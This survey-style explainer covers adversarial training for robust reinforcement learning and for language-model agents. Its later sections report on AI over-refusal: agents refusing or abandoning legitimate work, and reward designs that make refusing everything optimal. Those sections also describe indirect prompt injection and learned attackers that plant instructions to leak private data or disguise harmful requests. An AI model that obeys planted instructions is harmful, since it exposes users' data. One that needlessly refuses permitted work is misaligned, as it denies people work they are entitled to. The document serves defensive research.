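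The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so what matters is how often the assumption holds. In a hypothetical example, a robot in a 10-meter corridor with an exit at each end should walk to the nearer exit. An adversary that can shift the robot's position reading by up to 10 centimeters can make it choose the wrong exit only between 4.9 and 5.1 meters, which is 2% of the corridor. Li and colleagues prove that exceptions like these occur only close to a tie between the best actions or a jump in their values. They argue that such states are very rare in complex tasks.

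Rare states can still matter. If the robot takes 5-centimeter steps and chooses a new direction before each one, the adversary can turn it around at every step and keep it in the middle forever. The adversary can't trap a robot that always walks left, but that robot has to cross the whole corridor when it starts beside the right-hand exit. Robustness and optimality therefore conflict in this corridor for policies that use only the current reading. A robot that remembers and follows its first choice avoids most of the conflict, since it walks at most 20 centimeters farther than necessary.

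*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version of the theory that builds the assumption into the problem definition by forbidding the adversary any false reading that would change the best action. The theory again assumes a finite list of actions, although the experiments include simulated robots whose motors accept any torque within a range. The condition can hold only approximately on such robots, because the best torque usually shifts a little whenever the state does.

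### Why ordinary training leaves policies fragile

In practice, small changes to the readings can ruin a well-trained policy's performance, even if the optimal policy that ordinary training aims for is robust. Li and colleagues trace this vulnerability to how training measures error.

Suppose the corridor robot has learned its task except in slivers 1 millimeter wide, one every 10 centimeters, where it turns the wrong way. Without an adversary, it makes this mistake in 1% of positions, which hardly affects its return. But an adversary that can shift the position reading by up to 10 centimeters can move it into a sliver from anywhere in the corridor.

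Standard algorithms reduce the average error of their value estimates, which slivers like these barely affect. The 2024 paper constructs a problem in which the average error can be arbitrarily small while almost every state has a misleading reading nearby. In the same problem, keeping the largest error small enough limits misleading readings to states near those where the best actions are truly tied in value. The paper's algorithm therefore trains on an approximation of the largest error.

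### How the strongest adversary creates a trap

Adversarial training, by contrast, often produces robust policies with low returns. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) examined why this happens even when, in theory, a single policy can be best in both return and robustness. They compared standard policy optimization, which maximizes the return without disturbances, with adversarially robust policy optimization (ARPO), which maximizes the return under the strongest adversary.

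Both methods improve a policy by small steps in the direction that raises their objective fastest. They can stop at a first-order stationary policy, where the gradient is zero and so gives no direction for improvement, even though other policies may have a higher return. Li and colleagues prove that ARPO approaches a stationary policy under smoothness and convexity assumptions, which they acknowledge may not strictly hold for deep networks. The proof does not establish how good that policy will be.

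Their smallest example has two states and two actions. The labels used here are invented, but the numbers are unchanged. In the good state, the protagonist earns 0.5 per step whatever it does. In the poor state, it loses 0.1 per step by coasting and 0.45 by trying. Trying gives a 30% chance of moving from the poor state to the good one and an 80% chance of staying in the good one. Coasting leads to the poor state 99% of the time from either state. The discount factor is 0.9, and the adversary can make either state look like the other. The table gives the return averaged over the two starting states.

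| Policy | Undisturbed | Strongest adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Try in both states | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Try only in the good state | 0.22 | −2.09 |
| Coast in both states | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Try only in the poor state | −2.09 | −2.09 |

Trying in both states is the best policy with or without the adversary, so optimality and robustness do not conflict here. Suppose training starts from a policy that coasts in both states. Under ordinary training, the protagonist first learns to try in the good state, which immediately raises the return. Once it tries in the good state more than about 78% of the time, trying in the poor state also raises the return, and training reaches the best policy.

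The strongest adversary blocks this route by swapping the two states' appearance as soon as the protagonist treats them differently, so the protagonist tries in the poor state and coasts in the good one. If the protagonist instead raises its probability of trying by the same amount in both states, the adversary gains nothing by swapping their appearance, but the return falls from −0.65 to about −0.94 before rising to 1.03. Every small step away from coasting therefore lowers the worst-case return, so ARPO stays at the coasting policy. In a similar two-state example, about a third of starting policies ended at a poor policy of this kind.

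### Replacing the most harmful reading with the most confusing one

Li and colleagues propose bilevel ARPO, or BARPO, which changes what the adversary tries to achieve. ARPO's adversary looks for the false readings that lower the return most. BARPO's looks for the reading that changes the protagonist's behavior most:

$$\nu^{\diamond}(s)=\arg\max_{s'\in B(s)}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s')\big)$$

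Here $B(s)$ is the set of permitted readings, and the KL divergence compares the protagonist's action probabilities for the true and false readings. The protagonist then maximizes its return under the false readings. A big change in behavior is often but not always harmful, so the return under this adversary is never lower than under the strongest one.

In the two-state example, this adversary swaps the states' appearance whenever the protagonist treats them differently, even if the swap helps the protagonist. A protagonist that coasts in both states can now improve, because if it starts trying when it sees the poor state, the swap makes it try in the good state instead, and its return rises. The best policy stays the same because it acts identically in both states, so false readings don't affect it. Reward-preserving attacks also limit the adversary, but they can change which policy is best.

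The practical version adds BARPO's objective, weighted by $\kappa$, to the ordinary PPO objective, which Li and colleagues call guidance. They raised the limit on false readings from zero to its full value over the first three quarters of training. Training took about twice as long as with ordinary PPO. They trained each method 17 times per robot and reported the agent with median performance.

The six attacks on the finished policies ranged from random noise to adversaries trained against each policy. Each cell in the table gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under any of the six.

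| Robot | Ordinary PPO | ARPO | BARPO without guidance | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 2101 / 1001 | 3675 / 1037 | 3684 / 1340 |
| Walker2d | 4662 / 336 | 2095 / 1270 | 4287 / 3473 | 4732 / 2699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 1412 / 1079 | 3619 / 3337 | 4837 / 3181 |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 1709 / 1648 | 3647 / 2659 | 5024 / 2825 |

ARPO made every robot more robust but lowered its undisturbed return by 32% to 72%. BARPO without guidance outperformed ARPO on all four robots, both with and without attacks, although its advantage under attack on Hopper was negligible. To the extent that these attacks approximate the worst case, ARPO's level of robustness can be achieved with a smaller loss of undisturbed return.

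The failure is clearest on Humanoid, a harder task with 348 sensor values. ARPO's undisturbed return was 551, compared with 5,227 for ordinary PPO and 6,177 for BARPO without guidance. Under the most harmful of four attacks, ARPO scored 522 and BARPO without guidance scored 5,871. These tests left out the two attacks that train a second agent.

Adding the ordinary objective to ARPO as guidance helped less than changing the adversary. Guidance restored most of the lost performance at the expense of robustness. On Ant, ARPO with guidance had an undisturbed return of about 5,390, higher than BARPO's, but its lowest return under attack was only 1,185.

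Li and colleagues also report robustness as the percentage of undisturbed return that a policy loses under attack. ARPO is the best method on Ant by that measure, losing 3% compared with BARPO's 44%, but BARPO's return under attack is 71% higher than ARPO's. This kind of percentage favors overly cautious policies because their undisturbed return is already low, which leaves them less to lose.

### The trade-off that remains

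BARPO did not remove the tension entirely. Changing the weight $\kappa$ on the robust objective still exchanges one kind of performance for the other on some robots:

| Robot | $\kappa=0.1$ | $\kappa=0.3$ | $\kappa=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5133 / 749 | 4837 / 3181 | 3843 / 3436 |
| Ant | 5596 / 439 | 5557 / 1413 | 5024 / 2825 |

On HalfCheetah, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the undisturbed return by 6% and more than quadruples the return under attack. Raising it to 1 lowers the undisturbed return by another 994 points and adds only 255 under attack. If one policy could have the best return in both conditions, perfect training would find it at any of these weights. Either training falls short or the theory's condition fails on these robots, where the attacks could use any reading within the limit, including readings that change the best action. The experiments do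 not show which explanation is correct.

### Several policies, or a different objective

A single policy has to balance attacks that may never come against attacks that may. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) instead keep a small set of policies and adapt among them after deployment. The set contains only non-dominated policies. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well against every attack and better against at least one. Some invented returns show the idea:

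| Policy | No attack | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| B | 85 | 75 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 45 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 25 |

B dominates D, so the agent can discard D. A minimax designer would deploy C and earn 60 whenever nobody attacked. An agent that keeps A, B and C can try each, compare their returns and use A in calm conditions. The set should be small because each extra policy takes time to try. The approach suits repeated tasks where a bad run is tolerable, but it offers less protection when the first successful attack destroys the robot.

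In *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) keep one policy but change the objective. They minimize an approximation of regret because they consider maximizing the worst-case return too conservative.

How robust a policy looks depends on the return it is compared with. A robot that stands still loses nothing under attack relative to its own undisturbed return, so it looks perfectly robust, even though it has a large regret relative to the best achievable return. An objective that penalizes only the drop from the policy's own undisturbed return therefore needs another term that rewards good performance.

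### Results against thousands of attackers

All these comparisons depend on finding harmful attacks. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (September 2026) used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200. It also introduced Advis, a training method that estimates the return under attack from runs already recorded without one.

Advis calculates bounds on how far the permitted false readings could move the policy's output. It assumes that the adversary makes good actions as unlikely, and bad actions as likely, as those bounds allow. Importance sampling reweights each recorded run by how much more or less likely its actions would be under attack. Suppose the policy chose two recorded actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and under attack those probabilities would be 0.25 and 0.6. The run's weight is $(0.25/0.5)\times(0.6/0.4)=0.75$.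 Training raises the reweighted return or narrows its gap from the ordinary return. It needs no second agent or extra runs.

The table compares Advis with three established methods. SA-Reg penalizes the policy for acting differently on true and false readings, PA-ATLA alternates between training the policy and training an adversary against it, and WocaR-RL trains an extra critic to estimate worst-case returns. Each cell gives the undisturbed return, then the return against the most harmful attacker.

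| Robot | SA-Reg | PA-ATLA | WocaR-RL | Advis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4903 / 3796 | 4294 / 1934 | 5666 / −89 | 4781 / 4111 |
| Hopper | 3555 / 1129 | 3106 / 615 | 3317 / 596 | 2600 / 1569 |
| Walker2d | 6129 / 401 | 5781 / 1624 | 6403 / 185 | 4627 / 2155 |

Advis had the highest worst-case return on every robot, but its undisturbed return was 16% to 28% below the best for that robot. No other method beat it in both conditions, so these results do not show whether the loss was avoidable. BARPO's published Hopper scores, 3,684 undisturbed and 1,340 under attack, suggest that much of the loss might have been avoidable, but BARPO was tested against different attackers.

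The choice of attackers and software can greatly change a method's apparent robustness. WocaR-RL's worst-case return on HalfCheetah was 2,270 in the BARPO experiments and −89 in these later tests, which used more attackers but also a new implementation without the SA-Reg penalty that earlier versions included. The 2026 paper also reports a coding error in the original SA-Reg software. Later programs inherited the error, which weakened the search for harmful readings early in training.

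Judging an agent by a single attacker out of thousands can be too conservative, so the paper also reports CVaR over the attackers. Advis led on HalfCheetah and Hopper for every worst fraction from 1% to 10%. On Walker2d, it led SA-Reg only up to about 2%, or the worst 47 attackers. At larger fractions, SA-Reg did better both with and without an attack, so a designer who can tolerate a few very harmful attackers has good reason to prefer SA-Reg. As with adversarial herding, these fractions are not probabilities of attack.

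### What carries over to pushes and slippery floors

The theorem that optimal and robust policies coincide does not extend to changes in the environment. A policy resists false readings if it acts well on all the readings that the adversary can show. As Li and colleagues point out, this does not guarantee good performance when the dynamics change, because the protagonist has already chosen its action from a correct reading. For example, a walker that ignores every sensor error can still slip on ice. In the linear control problem, even the exact robust solution performed worse in calm conditions, so optimizing for the worst case can itself reduce performance there.

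However, the trap in the two-state example may carry over. A robot that stands still is safe from many kinds of push, but its first clumsy steps may make it more likely to fall before it learns a gait that is both fast and stable. This would fit the results in which RARL and other adversarial methods scored lower than another policy both with and without disturbances. BARPO's experiments do not test the idea, since they never change a robot's mass or push it. Its remedy does not transfer directly either, because its adversary compares the protagonist's responses to two readings of the same state, and that comparison isn't possible with a push.

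Researchers could look for the trap by starting adversarial training from a policy that already performs well. If training kept the higher return and the policy did at least as well in the worst case as one trained from scratch, the cautious policy learned from scratch would have been a trap. If the return fell to the same level from every good starting point, the objective would be the more likely cause, although a failure shared by all the runs could produce the same result.

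## Language-model agents trained against a learned attacker

A language-model agent uses tools such as a browser or an email client to carry out a user's request. It observes the web pages, messages and files that these tools return. Strangers write much of this text, and one of them may plant an instruction in it, such as telling the agent to send them the user's password. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. Like a false sensor reading, the planted instruction does harm only by changing what the agent does.

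Safety and usefulness often don't conflict, because an ideal agent would treat the planted instruction as mere page content and finish its task. But they conflict when an attacker can change a fact the task depends on, such as a price, or when the user has asked the agent to follow the instructions in a document. An over-conservative agent refuses or abandons legitimate work because something in it might be an attack.

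### An attacker that writes on the page

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to plant instructions and another to ignore them. Their method, ARLAS, uses BrowserGym, a collection of simulated web tasks. The agent has invented private data and up to five steps to finish its task. At each step, the attacker reads the page and writes an injection, which the software inserts at a random line. A program then checks whether the agent's action contains any of the private data.

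| How the run ends | Attacker's reward | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Private data leaks | +1 | −1 |
| Agent completes the task | −1 | +1 |
| Agent fails or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

The paper calls this a zero-sum game, but both players lose in the last row. The attacker therefore gains nothing by making the task impossible, which is what the worst-case adversary did when it sealed off mazes. The agent loses as much by giving up as by leaking a password.

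Training has four steps:

1. Larger models play both roles for 10,000 runs, and the smaller models learn to imitate the runs in which their side succeeded.
2. The newest agent plays against attackers drawn at random from all versions so far, which keeps it from forgetting old defenses.
3. The newest attacker plays only against the newest agent, so it has to look for weaknesses that remain.
4. Both models learn from the final rewards, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

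### Safer with one model but not the other

On BrowserGym tasks it had not trained on, an agent built on Google's Gemma 3 12B leaked less and completed more tasks as training went on. With no attacker present, it did about as well as an agent trained only to complete tasks, so there was no obvious loss of nominal performance. The physical robot studies lacked this comparison with a well-trained ordinary policy.

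The results for Qwen3 14B, a model from Alibaba, were less favorable. Against the strongest attacker, training raised task success from 30% to 38% but also raised leaks from 12% to 17%. The reward function penalizes a leak no more than a failed task, so an agent that completes more tasks receives more reward even if it leaks more often.

Wang and colleagues also tested the agents on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark with different tasks and attacks. The Gemma results were:

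| Training | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| Tasks only | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Automated attacker with frozen weights | 6.5% | 25.7% |
| ARLAS without past attackers | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| SPAG, a method first used for word games | 5.4% | 26.2% |
| ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |

On AgentDojo, ARLAS lowered attack success by less than one percentage point, and SPAG did equally well. For Qwen, attack success fell from 1.6% to 1.4% and task success rose from 30.2% to 31.2%. These results give only weak support for ARLAS in particular, although leaving out past attackers removed the gain in safety.

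### Why a reward for safety alone invites refusal

Suppose an agent earns 1 for every run without a security failure and −1 for every run with one. An agent that refuses all work always earns 1. An agent that does the work can at best equal that, and earns less on average if there is any chance that an attack succeeds. Refusing everything is therefore an optimal policy, like standing still in the floor-crossing example, so better training will not remove the problem.

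*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for adding a separate reward for finishing the legitimate part of a task. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a small penalty for safe but unfinished work. The table compares the agent's rewards.

| Outcome | Safety only | ARLAS | CoER | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, task finished | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
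| Safe, task unfinished | 1 | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Attack succeeds, task finished | −1 | run ends at −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Attack succeeds, task unfinished | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Suppose an attempt will finish the task unless a leak ends the run first, and an attack succeeds with probability $q$. Refusing is better than attempting the task for any $q$ above zero under the safety-only reward, only when $q$ exceeds 50% under AgentSafeEvo's reward, only when $q$ exceeds 60% under CoER's, and never under ARLAS's. The last three rewards discourage needless refusal so strongly that they may make the agent reckless. If a leak does 99 times as much harm as a finished task does good, and refusing is worth nothing, the agent should refuse whenever $q$ exceeds 1%.

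### Ordinary work after adversarial training

CoER's attacker can plant several injections during a run and revise each one after seeing how the agent responded to the last. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B and tested it in seven domains from AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn. "Safe completion" means the agent finished the task and the attack failed.

| Training | Task success, no attack | Attack success | Safe completion under attack |
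|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Fixed attacks | 75.6% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Learned attacker, newest opponents only | 80.0% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Learned attacker, past opponents included | 79.2% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then demonstrations | 80.5% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Training on fixed attacks cut the success rate of such attacks from 13.1% to 5.0%, but an adaptive attacker still succeeded in 31% of runs.

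The largest gain came from the last stage. The team ran its trained attackers against two stronger language models, kept the runs in which those models stayed safe and finished the task, and trained the agent to imitate those runs. The resulting agent did at least as well in every column. Adversarial training had therefore left attack success at 25.8% because it failed to find a better policy, not because the reward required it. The 0.2% attack success may understate the remaining risk, because the test used the same fixed attacker against every agent and did not train it against the final one.

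In AgentSafeEvo, the attacker writes the whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the text the tools return. The base model was Qwen3-8B. The middle column gives results for an agent trained against an attacker that never improved. Lower is better in the first four rows, and higher is better in the rest.

| Test | Untrained | Frozen attacker | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
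| Agent-SafetyBench, attack success | 49.1% | 31.0% | 17.8% |
| AgentHarm, harm score | 50.4 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| MCP Security Bench, attack success | 60.4% | 38.6% | 31.3% |
| AgentDojo, task success under attack | 53.6% | 61.4% | 66.5% |
| BFCL-V3, choosing and calling functions | 66.1% | 66.7% | 66.0% |
| ALFWorld, planning in a simulated house | 30.3% | 30.9% | 43.7% |
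| ToolHop, combining several tools | 21.8% | 39.4% | 48.0% |

Ordinary task success rose or stayed about the same. A filter that removes suspicious text lowered attack success on AgentDojo to 16.4%, but it left task success under attack at 47.4%, below the untrained agent's. The trained agent was still far from secure, as the final attacker's success rate fell from 92.6% against the untrained model to 49.8% against the final agent.

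AgentSafeEvo's attacker receives the negative of the agent's average reward, so it can gain by writing impossible tasks. To counter this, Wang, Wen and colleagues give more weight to tasks on which the agent's reward varies between attempts, an idea close to the learnability score for mazes. When they applied these weights only to the attacker's updates, attack success on Agent-SafetyBench fell further, to 14.1%, but accuracy on ALFWorld dropped to 29.1%. Selecting an agent by attack success alone would therefore have favored the less useful one. Wang, Wen and colleagues did not test a safety-only reward, so their results do not show how much refusal the second reward prevented.

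### Paying the attacker only for spoiled successes

In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) reward the attacker only when it turns a success into a failure, so it gets no reward for failures that would have happened anyway. They save a run in which the agent completed a form-filling task, replay it up to a chosen step, insert an injection and let the agent continue.

This resembles PAIRED's estimate of regret, with the agent's own undisturbed run in place of the antagonist. But PAIRED's two solvers face the same maze, whereas here the successful run took place before the injection. The language model that simulates the web pages sometimes removes a button the task needs when it adds the planted text. Hashmi and colleagues don't check whether the task is still possible afterwards, so the attacker may sometimes earn its reward by making the task impossible.

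The agent first trained on ordinary tasks, without the attacker. This training favored tasks the agent could solve about half the time, and another language model judged whether it had completed each one.

| Stage | Completed, no attack | Completed, learned attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.9% | 48.1% |
| After ordinary training | 79.3% | 54.3% |
| After one round with an attacker | 77.3% | 53.7% |
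| After three rounds | 81.3% | 57.5% |

Two thirds of the improvement under attack came before the agent had encountered any injections. A more capable agent was harder to divert, just as a better simulator helped the walking robot TopA more than its adversary did. The first adversarial round lowered both scores slightly, but later rounds more than made up for the loss. Stopping after one round would have suggested a trade-off that further training removed. However, the differences are small and come from repeated tests of one trained agent rather than several training runs.

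### Needless refusal in chat models

Researchers can measure over-caution more directly in chat models, by counting how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains a single model to play both attacker and defender.

They prove that at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified game the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof is that refusing is never unsafe, so a defender that gave an unsafe answer to some prompt could do better by refusing everything. The theorem does not guarantee that the defender will be useful. If the attacker has a prompt for which no answer scores higher than a refusal, then it is also an equilibrium for the attacker to always send that prompt and the defender to always refuse.

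The training therefore includes harmless requests. The attacker rewrites half of its starting prompts to hide a harmful purpose and the other half to make a harmless request look suspicious. It wins if the defender helps with the first kind or refuses the second. *CoDeL* (2026), a defense for tool-using agents, also mixes clean inputs with attacked ones.

The next table gives results before and after training. The first two columns of results use disguised requests, and the last uses plain ones.

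| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Refused disguised harmless requests | Refused plain harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 0.8% → 3.4% | 12.8% → 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 0.8% → 2.1% | 5.2% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 0.8% → 3.1% | 4.4% → 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 1.6% → 6.4% | 7.6% → 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, earlier safety training removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 0.8% → 19.4% | 1.2% → 8.0% |

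Harmful compliance fell sharply for every model. Needless refusal rose for harmless requests that looked like attacks, but fell for plain harmless requests in every model except the last. Whether this is over-conservative depends on how common each kind of request is. If disguised harmful requests and the harmless requests that resemble them were equally common, the ordinary Llama model would refuse about one more harmless request for every ten harmful answers it avoided. If the harmless ones were 100 times as common, it would refuse about ten more for every harmful answer it avoided.

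Other training methods made models refuse much more often. LLM-LAT, which trains against disturbances to a model's internal signals instead of its input text, almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama, but compliance with plain harmless requests fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. On the same model, a version of Self-RedTeam without private reasoning complied with only 52.8% of disguised harmless requests, while the full method, which adds private reasoning and supervised examples, complied with 93.6%. Both versions had the same rewards for harm and refusal, so the objective did not require the extra refusals.

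Refusal rates also don't capture every loss in usefulness. After self-play without supervised examples, Qwen2.5 14B still complied with 97.1% of plain harmless requests, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares the quality of its answers with those of another model, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Training only the defender on fixed attacks had a similar effect, so the learned attacker was not the main cause. Adding supervised examples brought the score back to 38.1%, but compliance with disguised harmful requests rose from 27.2% to 37.2%.

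### No unit for the strength of a text

These methods resemble robust reinforcement learning mostly in structure. Wang and colleagues draw on self-play in games and on population training, including the fictitious self-play used for the simulated car, but cite neither RARL nor robust Markov decision processes. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which alternates between training a chat model and its attacker, compares the two to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another tries to detect them. But *MaMa* (2026), a game-theoretic method for designing safe systems of agents, cites the RARL paper, and Hashmi and colleagues cite the paper that introduced PAIRED.

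A robot's designer can limit an adversary to 5 newtons and compare that with the forces the robot will meet. Text has no comparable unit, since changing one word can reverse an instruction while a page of nonsense may have no effect. ARLAS states no limit on its attacker's text. AdvSim2Real allows one injection per run and, in testing, limits each of the attacker's replies to 256 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that still leaves about $10^{1200}$ possible texts, too many to search for the worst one.

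Hashmi and colleagues showed that attackers under the same limits can differ greatly in strength. They kept the limits fixed but replaced their learned attackers with Kimi-K3, a much more capable model that had taken no part in training. The untrained agent's completion rate fell from 48.1% to 23.0%, and the fully trained agent's fell from 57.5% to 30.7%. Training had helped against an unfamiliar attacker, but the attackers used in training were far from the worst case.

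Developers can instead define the uncertainty set by what the attacker may change. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against many defending models at once. The attacker may alter one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and can try a limited number of attacks before submitting one. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules, and rejected attacks earn no reward. The defenders earn reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task.

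OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the attacker of the same name found successful injections in 84% of test scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections, those placed in the user's own messages. GPT-Red had finished training by then, so this figure measures resistance to a familiar attacker rather than to a new one trained against the finished model. OpenAI warns that a model can look safer by refusing more or becoming less capable, and reports that its tests of over-refusal and general ability found neither problem.
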